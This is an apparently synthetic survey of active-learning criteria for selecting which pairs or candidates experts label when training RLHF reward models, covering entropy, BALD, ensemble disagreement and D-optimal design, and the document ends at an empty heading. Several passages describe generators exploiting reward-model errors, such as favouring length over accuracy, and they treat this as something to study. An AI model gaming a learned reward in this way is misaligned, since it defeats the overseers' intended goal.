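# Active learning criteria for choosing which generated candidates experts should label when fine-tuning a reward model

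## The labelling loop and what a selection rule decides

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily express as a formula. The model being trained is the generator, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the policy. People judge some of its outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the generator then trains against the predictions. Most published work concerns language models, but drug discovery has the same arrangement. A generator proposes molecules, and a reward model, which chemists call a property predictor, estimates whether each one has a desired property, such as activity against a particular receptor.

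A generator produces far more outputs than a physician or medicinal chemist has time to assess, so someone has to choose which few the expert sees. Active learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this choice. The learner selects the examples to label, and the aim is to reach a given quality with fewer labels than a random sample would need. The selection rule, called an acquisition criterion, is applied to a pool of unlabelled candidates, each of which is one output or one pair of outputs.

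### One round of the loop

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as two alternating phases, one that learns the reward and one that trains the generator on it. Adding the selection of labels gives a round of this form:

1. Generate a pool. The current generator takes in prompts (a molecule generator may need none) and puts out several outputs for each.
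2. Score the pool. The reward model takes in each output and puts out a predicted reward, usually with an estimate of how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Select. The acquisition criterion takes in those predictions and the number of labels that the round can afford, and puts out a short list of candidates.
4. Label. Experts take the short list and return their judgements.
5. Retrain the reward model. Old and new labels go in, and an updated reward model comes out.
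6. Update the generator. The new reward model goes in, and a generator whose outputs score higher under it comes out.
7. Return to step 1, until the label budget runs out.

Step 6 needs a constraint, because a generator trained only to maximize the reward model's predictions will drift into outputs that no expert has judged. The usual objective is therefore $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the average predicted reward of output $y$ for prompt $x$ minus a penalty that grows as the generator $\pi$ moves away from its starting version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

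In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), the generator is a language model with nine billion parameters. It writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. The answers to each prompt form 120 possible pairs, so each round has 7,680 pairs, of which only 64 are labelled, one per prompt. The reward model and the generator then each take a small training step before the next 64 prompts. The labels come from a larger reward model that stands in for people. A source whose labels are treated as ground truth in an experiment is called an oracle.

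Some studies run only part of the loop. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) retrains the reward model after each batch of labels, but its answers come from 30 fixed language models, and no generator is trained until all the labels are in. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) also drops the repetition, choosing every pair before any labels arrive, on the grounds that waiting for labellers between choices is impractical. *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) runs the full loop. The generator trains for a set number of steps (250 in the plotted example, over four rounds), and its high-scoring molecules form the pool. A chemist reviews small batches from the pool, and the retrained predictor then replaces the old one in the generator's objective.

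### Ratings and choices

An expert can rate one candidate or choose between two. In the study by Nahal and colleagues, the chemist looks at a molecule with a high predicted score and rates their agreement with that prediction from 0 to 1. The retraining loss is the average error on the original data plus an average error on the new molecules, with each new molecule's term multiplied by the chemist's rating. The stated purpose of this weighting is to discount doubtful answers near 0.5, but the formula as written gives the least weight to molecules the chemist rejects outright, with a rating near 0.

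In language-model work, experts mostly choose between two answers instead of rating each one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) explains that people find it easier and more reliable to compare two answers than to give one an absolute score. A rating has no fixed reference point, so the expert has to supply one and keep it consistent from one answer to the next. However, a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information.

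To learn rewards from choices, the reward model needs an assumption about how choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training minimises the average of $-\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the labelled pairs, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the expert's choice.

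Suppose the reward model gives answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that an expert prefers A is 0.73. If the expert chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the expert chooses B, it is 1.31. The correction to the reward gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. If the gap were 4 instead of 1, the model would predict A with probability 0.98, and a vote for A would change almost nothing. Labelling such a pair would nearly always waste the expert's time, which is the basic reason to select which pairs experts label.

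Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change the formula's prediction, so comparisons determine only differences in reward, not its absolute level. Some inconsistency among experts is useful because how often they disagree about a pair indicates how far apart the two rewards are, whereas perfectly consistent experts would reveal only the order, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out.

### What the rule gets to choose

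"Selecting data" covers several decisions, and studies differ in which of them they hand to the criterion.

A selection rule can decide which prompts to label. Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues both label exactly one pair for every prompt, so their results don't measure how much skipping easy prompts could help. Both list prompt selection as future work. In Zhao and Jun's setup, each prompt comes with two answers, so the rule only chooses which prompts to send for labelling.

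A selection rule can only choose among the answers that have been generated for a prompt. Sixteen samples from one model may differ in little more than wording, while Melikidze and colleagues use 30 models from 12 families to get answers that vary in quality. The rule then picks a pair from the available answers, and 30 answers make 435 possible pairs per prompt. Scheid and colleagues describe the usual practice as sampling one or a few dozen answers and taking two at random.

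The last decision is how many labels to collect before retraining. Labelling one candidate at a time is ideal in principle, because each choice can use every earlier label, but experts work in sessions and retraining takes time. Larger batches risk redundancy. Ten near-identical molecules can all look informative before any is labelled, but once one is, labelling the other nine adds much less information.

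### Uncertainty that labels can and cannot reduce

Most criteria refer in some way to the reward model's uncertainty, which can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more labels would reduce. For example, a reward model trained only on judgements of answers about cooking may score answers about tax law very badly, but a modest number of labelled tax answers would correct much of the error. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that remains however many labels are collected. For example, if readers are evenly split between a terse and a chatty summary of the same article, both accurate, the best estimate of the probability that a reader prefers the terse one is still one half after a thousand labels.

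The reward model can output a probability near one half in both situations, but buying many labels is worthwhile only in the tax case. Telling the two apart requires an additional method, most often an ensemble of several reward models or of several output heads on one model. The disagreement among them serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### Accurate everywhere, or useful to the generator

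Whether a label is worth collecting also depends on what the reward model is for. The aim may be accuracy over the whole pool, or it may be a better generator, in which case errors that don't affect the generator are acceptable.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot can find the best route without learning every reward. The robot has four moves on a grid to collect food for a person, and it can ask the person to rate any of four foods. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends only on the apple and the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask only about those two, while a method that tries to learn all the rewards equally well would ask about all four. The resulting reward model has no information about the pear, which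 could matter if the grid's walls were moved.

The same gap appears in how people measure the accuracy of reward models for language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the true reward. This share depends on which pairs are tested. Benchmarks use a fixed collection, but during training the reward model scores only what the current generator writes, and accuracy on one set need not carry over to the other. Even a reward model that orders every pair correctly provides almost no training signal if it gives nearly equal rewards to all the outputs that the generator is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power of minus one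 third, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes their lower bound ten times longer. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not solve this in practice, because training pipelines commonly normalise them.

Theorists disagree about whether a reward model should rank all answers correctly or only identify the best one. Scheid and colleagues aim for low simple regret, which is the largest gap, over all prompts, between the best available answer and the one the learned reward model would pick. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) goes further, targeting uncertainty only in the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy, though its guarantees cover a simplified setting without prompts. Zhao and Jun object to regret as a criterion because a reward model that correctly identifies the best of three answers can still misorder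 the other two. They want every pair in the right order. Their objection matters most when the generator learns from the rewards of all its sampled answers, and least when the reward model only picks the best of a few.

On real data, pairs that work well for fine-tuning a generator can work poorly for training a reward model. One heuristic that Melikidze and colleagues tested always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model and assumes, without asking an annotator, that the large model's answer is better. Language models fine-tuned on these pairs gained 0.137 on average over four benchmarks, against 0.046 for random pairs. Reward models trained on the same pairs gained only 0.100 on a reward-model benchmark, against 0.278 for random pairs. The language models were fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator directly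 on the pairs without a separate reward model, so the result does not show that a poor reward model can produce a good generator.

### Counting the labels saved

The natural way to test a criterion is to compare it with a random baseline, which draws the same number of candidates uniformly from the same pool. The experimenter trains a reward model on each set at several labelling budgets and plots performance against the number of labels. The vertical gap between the two learning curves is the improvement at a fixed budget, and the horizontal gap is the number of labels the criterion saves in reaching the same performance as random selection.

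Headline results tend to report the horizontal gap between learning curves, which is the difference in labels needed to reach the same accuracy. This gap is easy to inflate because learning curves flatten. Suppose random choice takes a model from 70% to 71% between 20,000 and 60,000 labels. A criterion that is one point better at 20,000 can then be credited with saving 40,000 labels, or two thirds of the total, even though a rerun might erase the one-point difference. Melikidze and colleagues measured this run-to-run variation and treat gaps under 0.008 on their fine-tuning average, or under 0.02 on the reward-model benchmark, as noise.

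The saving in labels also depends on which model's performance is measured. With the two selection rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough for a fine-tuned model to beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs, a saving of at least five sixths. The reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match its performance on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of about a third.

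The budgets in that comparison are equal in finished pairs but not in judgements. Some of the heuristics require a judge to score four answers per prompt, or all 30, and then keep two, so they use far more judgements than random choice to produce the same number of pairs. Computation should be counted separately, because an active method that generates 30 answers in order to label two can reduce annotation while using more computation.

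The baseline should differ from the criterion only in how it selects candidates to label. Asghari and colleagues report that their method matches ordinary RLHF with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. But ordinary RLHF gathers all its labels on answers from the untrained generator, whereas their method updates the generator after every batch, so the tenfold gain combines the effects of selection and frequent updating. Their comparison with a version that also updates after every batch, but labels two of the 16 answers at random, better isolates the effect of selection. The thousandfold gain in the same report is a projection from a fitted curve to a million labels, well beyond the 200,000 training prompts they had.

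### A pool that the reward model helped to make

In textbook active learning, the pool is a fixed set of unlabelled examples, such as photographs, and the finished model will face more examples of the same kind. The learner influences only which examples get labels. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that in RLHF the learner also influences the distribution of the data.

Training moves a generator towards whatever the reward model scores highly, whether the high score reflects real quality or a mistake. Nahal and colleagues build their pool only from molecules whose overall score exceeds a threshold, and they cite earlier findings that molecules with high predicted scores include many false positives when checked in the laboratory or against an oracle. Such a pool contains many of the errors that the generator is exploiting.

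This makes random selection a strong baseline. Candidates drawn uniformly from such a pool already come from the region where the generator operates, so they have much of the relevance that a criterion would otherwise have to supply. That may be part of the reason random selection has been competitive in some of the experiments that Kaufmann and colleagues survey.

The labelling loop also makes selection rules harder to compare. Two rules can select from the same pool of candidates only in the first round. After that, different labels produce different reward models, which train different generators, which produce different pools. A result after several rounds therefore reflects both the rule and the candidates that its earlier selections led to.

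## Uncertainty and disagreement scores

The simplest acquisition criteria score each pair using the reward model's predictions. Some measure how close the predicted choice is to 50/50, and others measure how much several versions of the reward model disagree about it. A pair can score highest on one kind of measure and zero on the other.

### The formulas

In an ensemble of $M$ reward models, member $m$ assigns outputs A and B a reward difference $d_m = r_m(A) - r_m(B)$. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this difference into a probability $p_m = 1/(1+e^{-d_m})$ that an expert prefers A. The average of these probabilities across the ensemble is $\bar p$.

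Predictive entropy is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction:

$$H(\bar p) = -\bar p \ln \bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)$$

Entropy, measured in nats when using natural logarithms, is zero when $\bar p$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats (one bit) when $\bar p = 0.5$.

The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two outcomes, $|2\bar p - 1|$, and a margin criterion picks the pairs where it is smallest. In a choice between two outputs, the margin falls whenever the entropy rises, so the margin and entropy criteria pick the same pairs. So do least-confidence sampling and the variation ratio, $1-\max(\bar p, 1-\bar p)$. The four criteria can pick different items only when a label has three or more possible values. A single model's probability can replace $\bar p$, so none of them requires an ensemble. The entropy sampler in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark by Lee and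 colleagues for learning behaviour from preferences, uses a single predictor.

Ensemble variance measures the spread of the members' probabilities:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses this version and traces the idea to query by committee, a method from 1992. Using the variance of the reward differences instead would be a mistake. Differences of 8, 6, 6 and 4 have the same variance as differences of 3, 1, 1 and −1, but in the first case every member gives A at least a 98% chance of being preferred, so the label is almost certain in advance.

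Vote disagreement depends only on which output each ensemble member ranks higher. If a share $v$ of the members rank A higher, the score is $v(1-v)$. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses this definition. The measure is coarse for a small ensemble. Five members can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so in a pool of 150,000 pairs, the size Zhou and Biyik use, thousands could tie for the highest score.

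Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the members' separate predictions:

$$\mathrm{BALD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. The difference is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which member is right. It equals the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. It can also be calculated as the amount a label is expected to reduce the entropy over the parameters. Zhou and Biyik, who call the score InfoGain, show that the two calculations give the same result. The formula above is much easier to use because it requires only the entropy over a label's two possible values, rather than over a neural network's thousands or billions of parameters.

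### Four pairs, scored five ways

Suppose a four-member ensemble has scored four pairs, with the reward differences in the second column.

| Pair | Reward differences | Mean probability of A | Entropy | Margin | Variance | Vote disagreement | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | no winner | 0 |
| Split | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
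| Settled | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.95 | 0.191 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven | 3, 1, 1, −1 | 0.67 | 0.634 | 0.34 | 0.062 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

On the tied pair, every member predicts that experts will divide evenly, so if the members are right, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. On the split pair, two members give A an 88% chance and two give it 12%. They can't all be right, and labels would soon show which are wrong. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so entropy and margin don't distinguish an ambiguous pair from one the ensemble hasn't learned yet.

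BALD separates the split pair from the tied pair because it subtracts the average entropy of the members' own predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 on both pairs. Each member's own prediction has an entropy of 0.365 on the split pair, which gives a score of 0.33, and 0.693 on the tied pair, which gives a score of 0. On the uneven pair, the members' probabilities are 0.95, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27. Their average has an entropy of 0.634 and the members' own entropies average 0.484, so the score is 0.15.

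Bayes' rule confirms the BALD score for the split pair. Each of the four members starts with a weight of 0.25. If an expert chooses A, the weights of the two members that favoured A rise to 0.44 each, and the other two weights fall to 0.06 each. The entropy of the weights falls from 1.39 to 1.06 nats, and this drop of 0.33 nats equals the BALD score.

With a budget for two labels, an entropy criterion would select the tied pair and the split pair, while BALD would select the split pair and the uneven one. In a pool with hundreds of ties, selecting by entropy could use a whole round's budget on pairs whose labels provide little information.

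If the tied pair's differences were 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.01, its vote disagreement would be 0.25, the maximum and the same as the split pair's, although its BALD score would still be almost zero. Variance and BALD usually agree, since for small spreads BALD is close to the variance divided by $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. This divisor is smaller when the mean probability is near 0 or 1, which raises the BALD score of a pair where one prediction differs from an otherwise confident set. For example, probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.040 and a BALD score of 0.08, while 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.63 have a lower variance (0.024) but a higher BALD score (0.12).

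A BALD score of zero shows only that the ensemble members agree. A newly initialised ensemble whose outputs are all near zero would give every pair in the pool the same values as the tied pair, despite having learned nothing. BALD also scores each pair separately, so a batch of the highest-scoring pairs may contain near-duplicates. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) presents BAL-PM, which corrects this by rewarding variety among prompts.

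### Where the spread comes from

Variance, vote disagreement and BALD all need several reward models that fit the existing labels about equally well. The direct way to get them is to train separate networks with different starting weights and different samples of the data. Training time, memory and the computation needed to score the pool all grow in proportion to the number of networks, which keeps ensembles small. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used three networks, and Zhou and Biyik's ensemble has five.

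For large language models, sharing most of the network among ensemble members saves compute. Melo and colleagues freeze the language model, run it once over the data and store the resulting features. They then train an ensemble of adapters, small networks of a few million parameters each, on the stored features. This allows a single GPU to handle a base model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Epistemic neural networks, a related design, take a random number or vector as an extra input. Changing this input changes the prediction, so one network can supply any number of ensemble members. When only a small head on a shared backbone varies, each extra draw takes little compute.

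Dropout needs only one trained network, so training takes about as much compute as for a single model. Each time the network makes a prediction, dropout switches off a random subset of weights (30% in Zhou and Biyik's tests), and the spread over repeated predictions serves as the uncertainty score. The compute needed for scoring grows with the number of predictions. Researchers disagree about how accurately this spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

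Bayesian methods put a probability distribution over the network's weights. A Laplace approximation trains the network normally, then fits a Gaussian around the solution, making it wider in directions where the loss curves less. A Bayesian last layer keeps the earlier layers fixed after ordinary training and samples only the final layer's weights, often by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each setting of the weights in proportion to its probability. The walk has to run again after every new label, and Zhou and Biyik's version recorded 500 steps each time.

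Subspace inference, the paper's own proposal, relies on networks having many more weights than they need. It trains the network briefly on a few labels, saves snapshots of the weights along the way, and finds the 200 directions in which the snapshots vary most. It then treats only the position along those directions as uncertain. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy readings, maintains a Gaussian over that position and updates it after each label. The update is largest when the predicted probability is near one half and shrinks as the prediction approaches certainty.

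The filter updates on only the newest label, whereas the other methods in Zhou and Biyik's comparison retrained on all the labels after every new one. They report that, with active selection, the filter took 12 minutes, the ensemble roughly five times as long, the Laplace approximation 355 minutes and the last-layer method 780 minutes. When they limited the other methods to the filter's computing budget, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace versions failed to fit the preferences at all. But these reward models had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models built on large language models.

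### Disagreement sampling in games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues brought disagreement sampling into modern preference learning. People watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour. To choose the clips, the program drew ten times as many random pairs as it needed and kept those with the highest variance across its three reward models' predictions.

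They then replaced this rule with random choice but kept the ensemble. The comparison used labels simulated from the tasks' true rewards, with 700 labels per robotics task and 5,500 per Atari game. Results were averaged over five runs for robotics and three for Atari. They concluded that choosing by variance made performance worse on some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and said it would be better to choose by the expected value of the information.

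Later accounts of the same experiment differ. Gleave and Irving report an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), an Oxford master's thesis, calls the results mixed and notes that a 2018 follow-up system dropped the component and picked pairs at random. If three quarters means 11 of the 15 tasks, a rule with no effect would improve at least that many by chance about 6% of the time. Each task had only three to five runs, so the tally is weak evidence for either reading.

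Clarke investigated why the benefit was so unreliable, starting with CartPole, a task in which the program balances a pole on a moving cart. A simulated annotator always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and the ensemble had five networks. Clarke measured how many labels were needed before the program solved the task. Over 20 repeats, entropy, variation ratios, standard deviation and BALD were all statistically indistinguishable from random choice.

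A faulty uncertainty estimate could have caused this, so Clarke added 50 extra copies of one pair to a pool of 50. Random choice wasted labels on the copies and did much worse. BALD's performance hardly changed, so its scores were at least good enough to detect repeats. Clarke's preferred explanation is that CartPole was too easy. About 30 labels were enough to solve it, and an ensemble trained on so few labels estimates uncertainty poorly. Clarke cites earlier work on images in which BALD had no lead over random choice before about the fiftieth label.

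The second test bed was a four-by-four grid with a goal square and a lava square. When the program moved at random, about 95% of clips contained no reward of any kind, 4% ended in lava and 1% reached the goal. BALD and standard deviation needed fewer labels than choosing clips at random, averaged over three seeds. Variation ratios did significantly worse than standard deviation, which surprised Clarke.

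Ties, like the tied pair in the table, may be the reason. If 95% of clips receive zero reward, about 90% of random pairs are exact ties, which Clarke's annotator marked as equal. As the ensemble learns this, its predictions for those pairs approach one half. Variation ratios and entropy then rank these pairs highest, while BALD and standard deviation rank them low.

Batch size also mattered. In both CartPole and the grid, BALD needed more labels when it picked ten pairs at a time than when it picked one and retrained. Christiano and colleagues had started with a batch of 500.

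Clarke concludes that selection helps only when the task needs more than a few dozen labels and informative pairs occur often enough to reach the pool. On the grid, these pairs were also rare enough that random choice missed most of them. Clarke concedes that the grids were far from ideal because their sparse rewards are unlike most human judgements.

*B-Pref* compared samplers more systematically. It defines uniform, entropy and disagreement sampling, plus versions that shortlist uncertain pairs and then choose a diverse set from the shortlist. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement sampling for all its experiments on the grounds that it had reliably produced the best policies among the *B-Pref* methods. This choice shows that disagreement sampling had become the default, but it is not a new test of the method.

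*LEMUR* (2026), a more recent study of learning from several teachers with conflicting goals, was less favourable to selection. It compared uniform sampling with picking the highest-entropy pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. Entropy gave a modest gain, but uniform sampling recovered most of the achievable reward without the extra computation. The length of behaviour that each query covered mattered more than which clips it contained. Christiano and colleagues had also found longer clips much more helpful per comparison, so an experimenter with a fixed number of questions may do better to improve the questions first.

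### Language models that share a backbone

Gleave and Irving applied disagreement sampling to language models. They built each ensemble member from the same pretrained model, added a randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on a different random half of the data. The candidates were pairs of Reddit post summaries that people had already compared. At each step, the program drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the human label for the pair with the highest disagreement score, until it had 4,096 labels.

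Over five runs, neither uncertainty sampling nor ensemble variance significantly beat random choice. A rule that picked one ensemble member at random and took the pair with the highest reward according to that member didn't either. Melo and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of BALD, but the score in the paper is the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities.

Tied pairs like the one in the table are again a likely reason that uncertainty sampling did poorly. Melo and colleagues put the usual agreement between labellers on this kind of data at 60% to 75%, so such pairs are common. Gleave and Irving suspect that this disagreement outweighed the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Labellers may also make more errors on uncertain pairs, which the section on noisy labels covers. Selecting by variance should have avoided tied pairs, so its failure is more surprising.

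To find out what went wrong, they trained an oracle on the full set of human labels and drew new labels from its predictions. They then knew the true probability of each choice and could measure the ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. The square of 0.36 is 0.13, so even 42 models left most of the variation in error unexplained. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so they gave a fair estimate of how often the ensemble would be wrong overall, but its variance was a poor guide to which pairs it would get wrong.

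Gleave and Irving attribute this to the members' shared starting point. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labels changes a pretrained network only a little, so the members still represent every text in nearly the same way. Suppose this representation makes length easy to detect and factual accuracy hard. Each member can then fit the labels by rewarding length, and all four might score a long, false summary 3 points higher than a short, true one. This is the settled pair from the table. Because its variance and BALD score are zero, a disagreement criterion skips it in every round, while random choice would select such pairs as often as they occur.

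A shared backbone can also hide a difference between two answers. If its features for both are almost the same, every head gives them nearly equal rewards, even when an expert could easily choose between them. Freezing the backbone makes this worse because further labelling can't change its features.

Staying close to the pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few labels, but it also makes the ensemble members alike. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, or using methods that approximate an ensemble of thousands of members with less compute.

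Gleave and Irving's null result has other possible causes. Even a reward model of the same size trained on all 92,858 labels agreed with people on only 62% (±3 points) of test pairs, about twelve points better than guessing, which leaves little room for one way of choosing 4,096 labels to outperform another. The summary pairs may also have been about equally informative, in which case no criterion could have helped. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that summarisation might be an unusually poor task for active learning. Redundant batches are a less likely cause, since each choice came from a fresh random draw of 16.

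### Subspace inference and crowd-sourced labels

Zhou and Biyik's comparison is the most careful recent test of these scores on small networks. It covers 12 simulated control tasks (walking robots, a hand twirling a pen, mazes), with 12 runs on each. Every method started with 8 labelled pairs and then chose 60 more, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000. The labels were simulated, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. The comparison scored each method by the area under its learning curve, which tracks the probability the reward model gives to the correct choices on unseen pairs.

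| Method | Gain from BALD over random choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace inference | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

BALD has a statistically significant advantage over random selection with three of the five methods. An appendix to Zhou and Biyik's paper says that all five beat random selection, but the significance tests do not support this. Zhou and Biyik are more cautious when they discuss those tests, and conclude that active selection with their method performs only about as well as random selection.

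In the table, the method that gained most from selection was not the best one. With BALD, subspace inference beat the ensemble by 0.05 but gained only 0.01 over its own random baseline. Subspace inference with random labels must therefore have beaten the ensemble with labels chosen by BALD by about 0.04. On these tasks, fitting the reward model better improved results more than choosing the data better. Subspace inference still led when every method used five samples, so the number of samples doesn't explain its advantage.

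The choice of score also mattered. Neither subspace inference nor last-layer MCMC improved on random choice when vote disagreement or entropy replaced BALD. Zhou and Biyik rank BALD first, disagreement second and entropy last. Disagreement did especially badly on two tasks, which lowered its average, but the ranking still matches the order expected from the four-pair example.

Better reward models did not lead to better behaviour when Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train controllers on recorded data. All the methods, including random selection of what to label, produced controllers of similar quality.

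Zhou and Biyik then repeated the reward-learning test with crowd-sourced human labels for the same kind of task, with five runs on each. No method fitted these labels well, and none did better with active selection than with random choice. They attribute this to the labels coming from many people with different preferences, while their method assumes a single annotator and a belief with a single peak. If half the crowd wants a fast walk and the other half a steady one, no single reward function is right for everyone. Labels can then keep shifting the model in opposite directions, and the spread among its samples is a poor guide to what it still has to learn.

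The simulated labels were also unusually easy for the reward models to learn from. Zhou and Biyik generated them from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the models also assume, so the models only had to learn the reward. Even one person's choices may not follow that formula. Gleave and Irving's test also used human labels and found no benefit either, whereas Clarke's grid and Zhou and Biyik's main experiment, where disagreement scores clearly won, used simulated annotators. The two human tests differ in many other ways, including network size and the kind of task, so they cannot show whether the labels were the cause.

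## Criteria based on what a label teaches about other candidates

BALD and the other scores in the previous section rate each candidate separately, so a candidate can score high even if its label wouldn't improve any prediction the generator will rely on. Separate scoring also lets near-duplicates fill a batch. When Melo and colleagues selected pairs of Reddit summaries by BALD, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct.

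A criterion that accounts for what a label teaches about other candidates needs a measure of how the candidates are related. This measure is usually based on the feature vector, the list of numbers that the reward model computes for each candidate just before its final layer.

### The information in one comparison

The final layer of most reward models is linear. It multiplies each number in the feature vector $\phi(A)$ by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is $r_A = \beta^\top \phi(A)$. The probability $p$ of choosing A over B depends only on the difference $x = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$, because the Bradley–Terry formula computes $p$ from the reward difference $\beta^\top x$.

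Let $y$ be 1 if the expert chooses A and 0 if the expert chooses B. The log-likelihood of that choice is $y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $(y-p)\,x$, and differentiating again gives $-p(1-p)\,xx^\top$. Reversing the sign gives the Fisher information of the comparison:

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = p(1-p)\,xx^\top$$

This quantity does not depend on the label $y$, so the selection program can estimate it before the expert answers, using the current reward model's value of $p$.

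The matrix $xx^\top$ gives the direction and size of the difference between the two outputs' features. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. It peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, and falls to 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A comparison is therefore most informative when the outputs have very different features but are about equally likely to be preferred. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess match between a world champion and a novice, which reveals little about either player.

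Information from independent labels adds up. Let $V$ be the total from all the labels so far, plus a small constant on the diagonal to represent prior knowledge. The inverse $V^{-1}$ then approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, and the plausible weights form an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks as the determinant of $V$ grows. D-optimal design chooses labels that make this determinant as large as possible. One more comparison raises its logarithm by

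$$\ln\left(1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top V^{-1}x\right)$$

where $x^\top V^{-1}x$ is the current variance of the predicted reward difference for the pair.

Suppose the reward model has only two features, length and accuracy, and $V = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, so earlier labels have provided ten times as much information about length as about accuracy. The pool contains two pairs:

- The length pair differs only in length, with $x = (1, 0)$ and $p = 0.5$. Its gain is $\ln(1 + 0.25 \times 0.1) \approx 0.025$.
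- The accuracy pair differs only in accuracy, with $x = (0, 1)$ and $p = 0.9$. Its gain is $\ln(1 + 0.09 \times 1) \approx 0.086$.

Entropy sampling would select the length pair because the model gives each outcome a 50% chance. D-optimal design selects the accuracy pair, even though the model is 90% sure of the answer, because the label would make the estimated weight on accuracy more precise and so improve the prediction for every other pair that differs in accuracy. If the model's estimate stayed at 0.9, D-optimal design would keep choosing pairs like this one for 29 labels. By then the information about accuracy would have reached 3.6, and the length pair would score slightly higher on the D-optimal criterion.

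D-optimal design is closely related to BALD because the entropy of a Gaussian distribution is half the log-determinant of its covariance, plus a constant. When the uncertainty about the weights is roughly Gaussian, the D-optimal gain is about twice the BALD score, so the two criteria rank single pairs in nearly the same order. D-optimal design has the practical advantages of needing one matrix instead of an ensemble and extending easily to batches.

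Its weakness is that it assumes fixed features. Retraining a deep reward model changes $\phi$ as well as $\beta$, so the matrix describes only the network's current state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, warns that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are. Poor features also mislead the criterion, as they do an ensemble on a shared backbone, because it assigns almost no gain to two answers with almost the same feature vector.

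### Which predictions should improve

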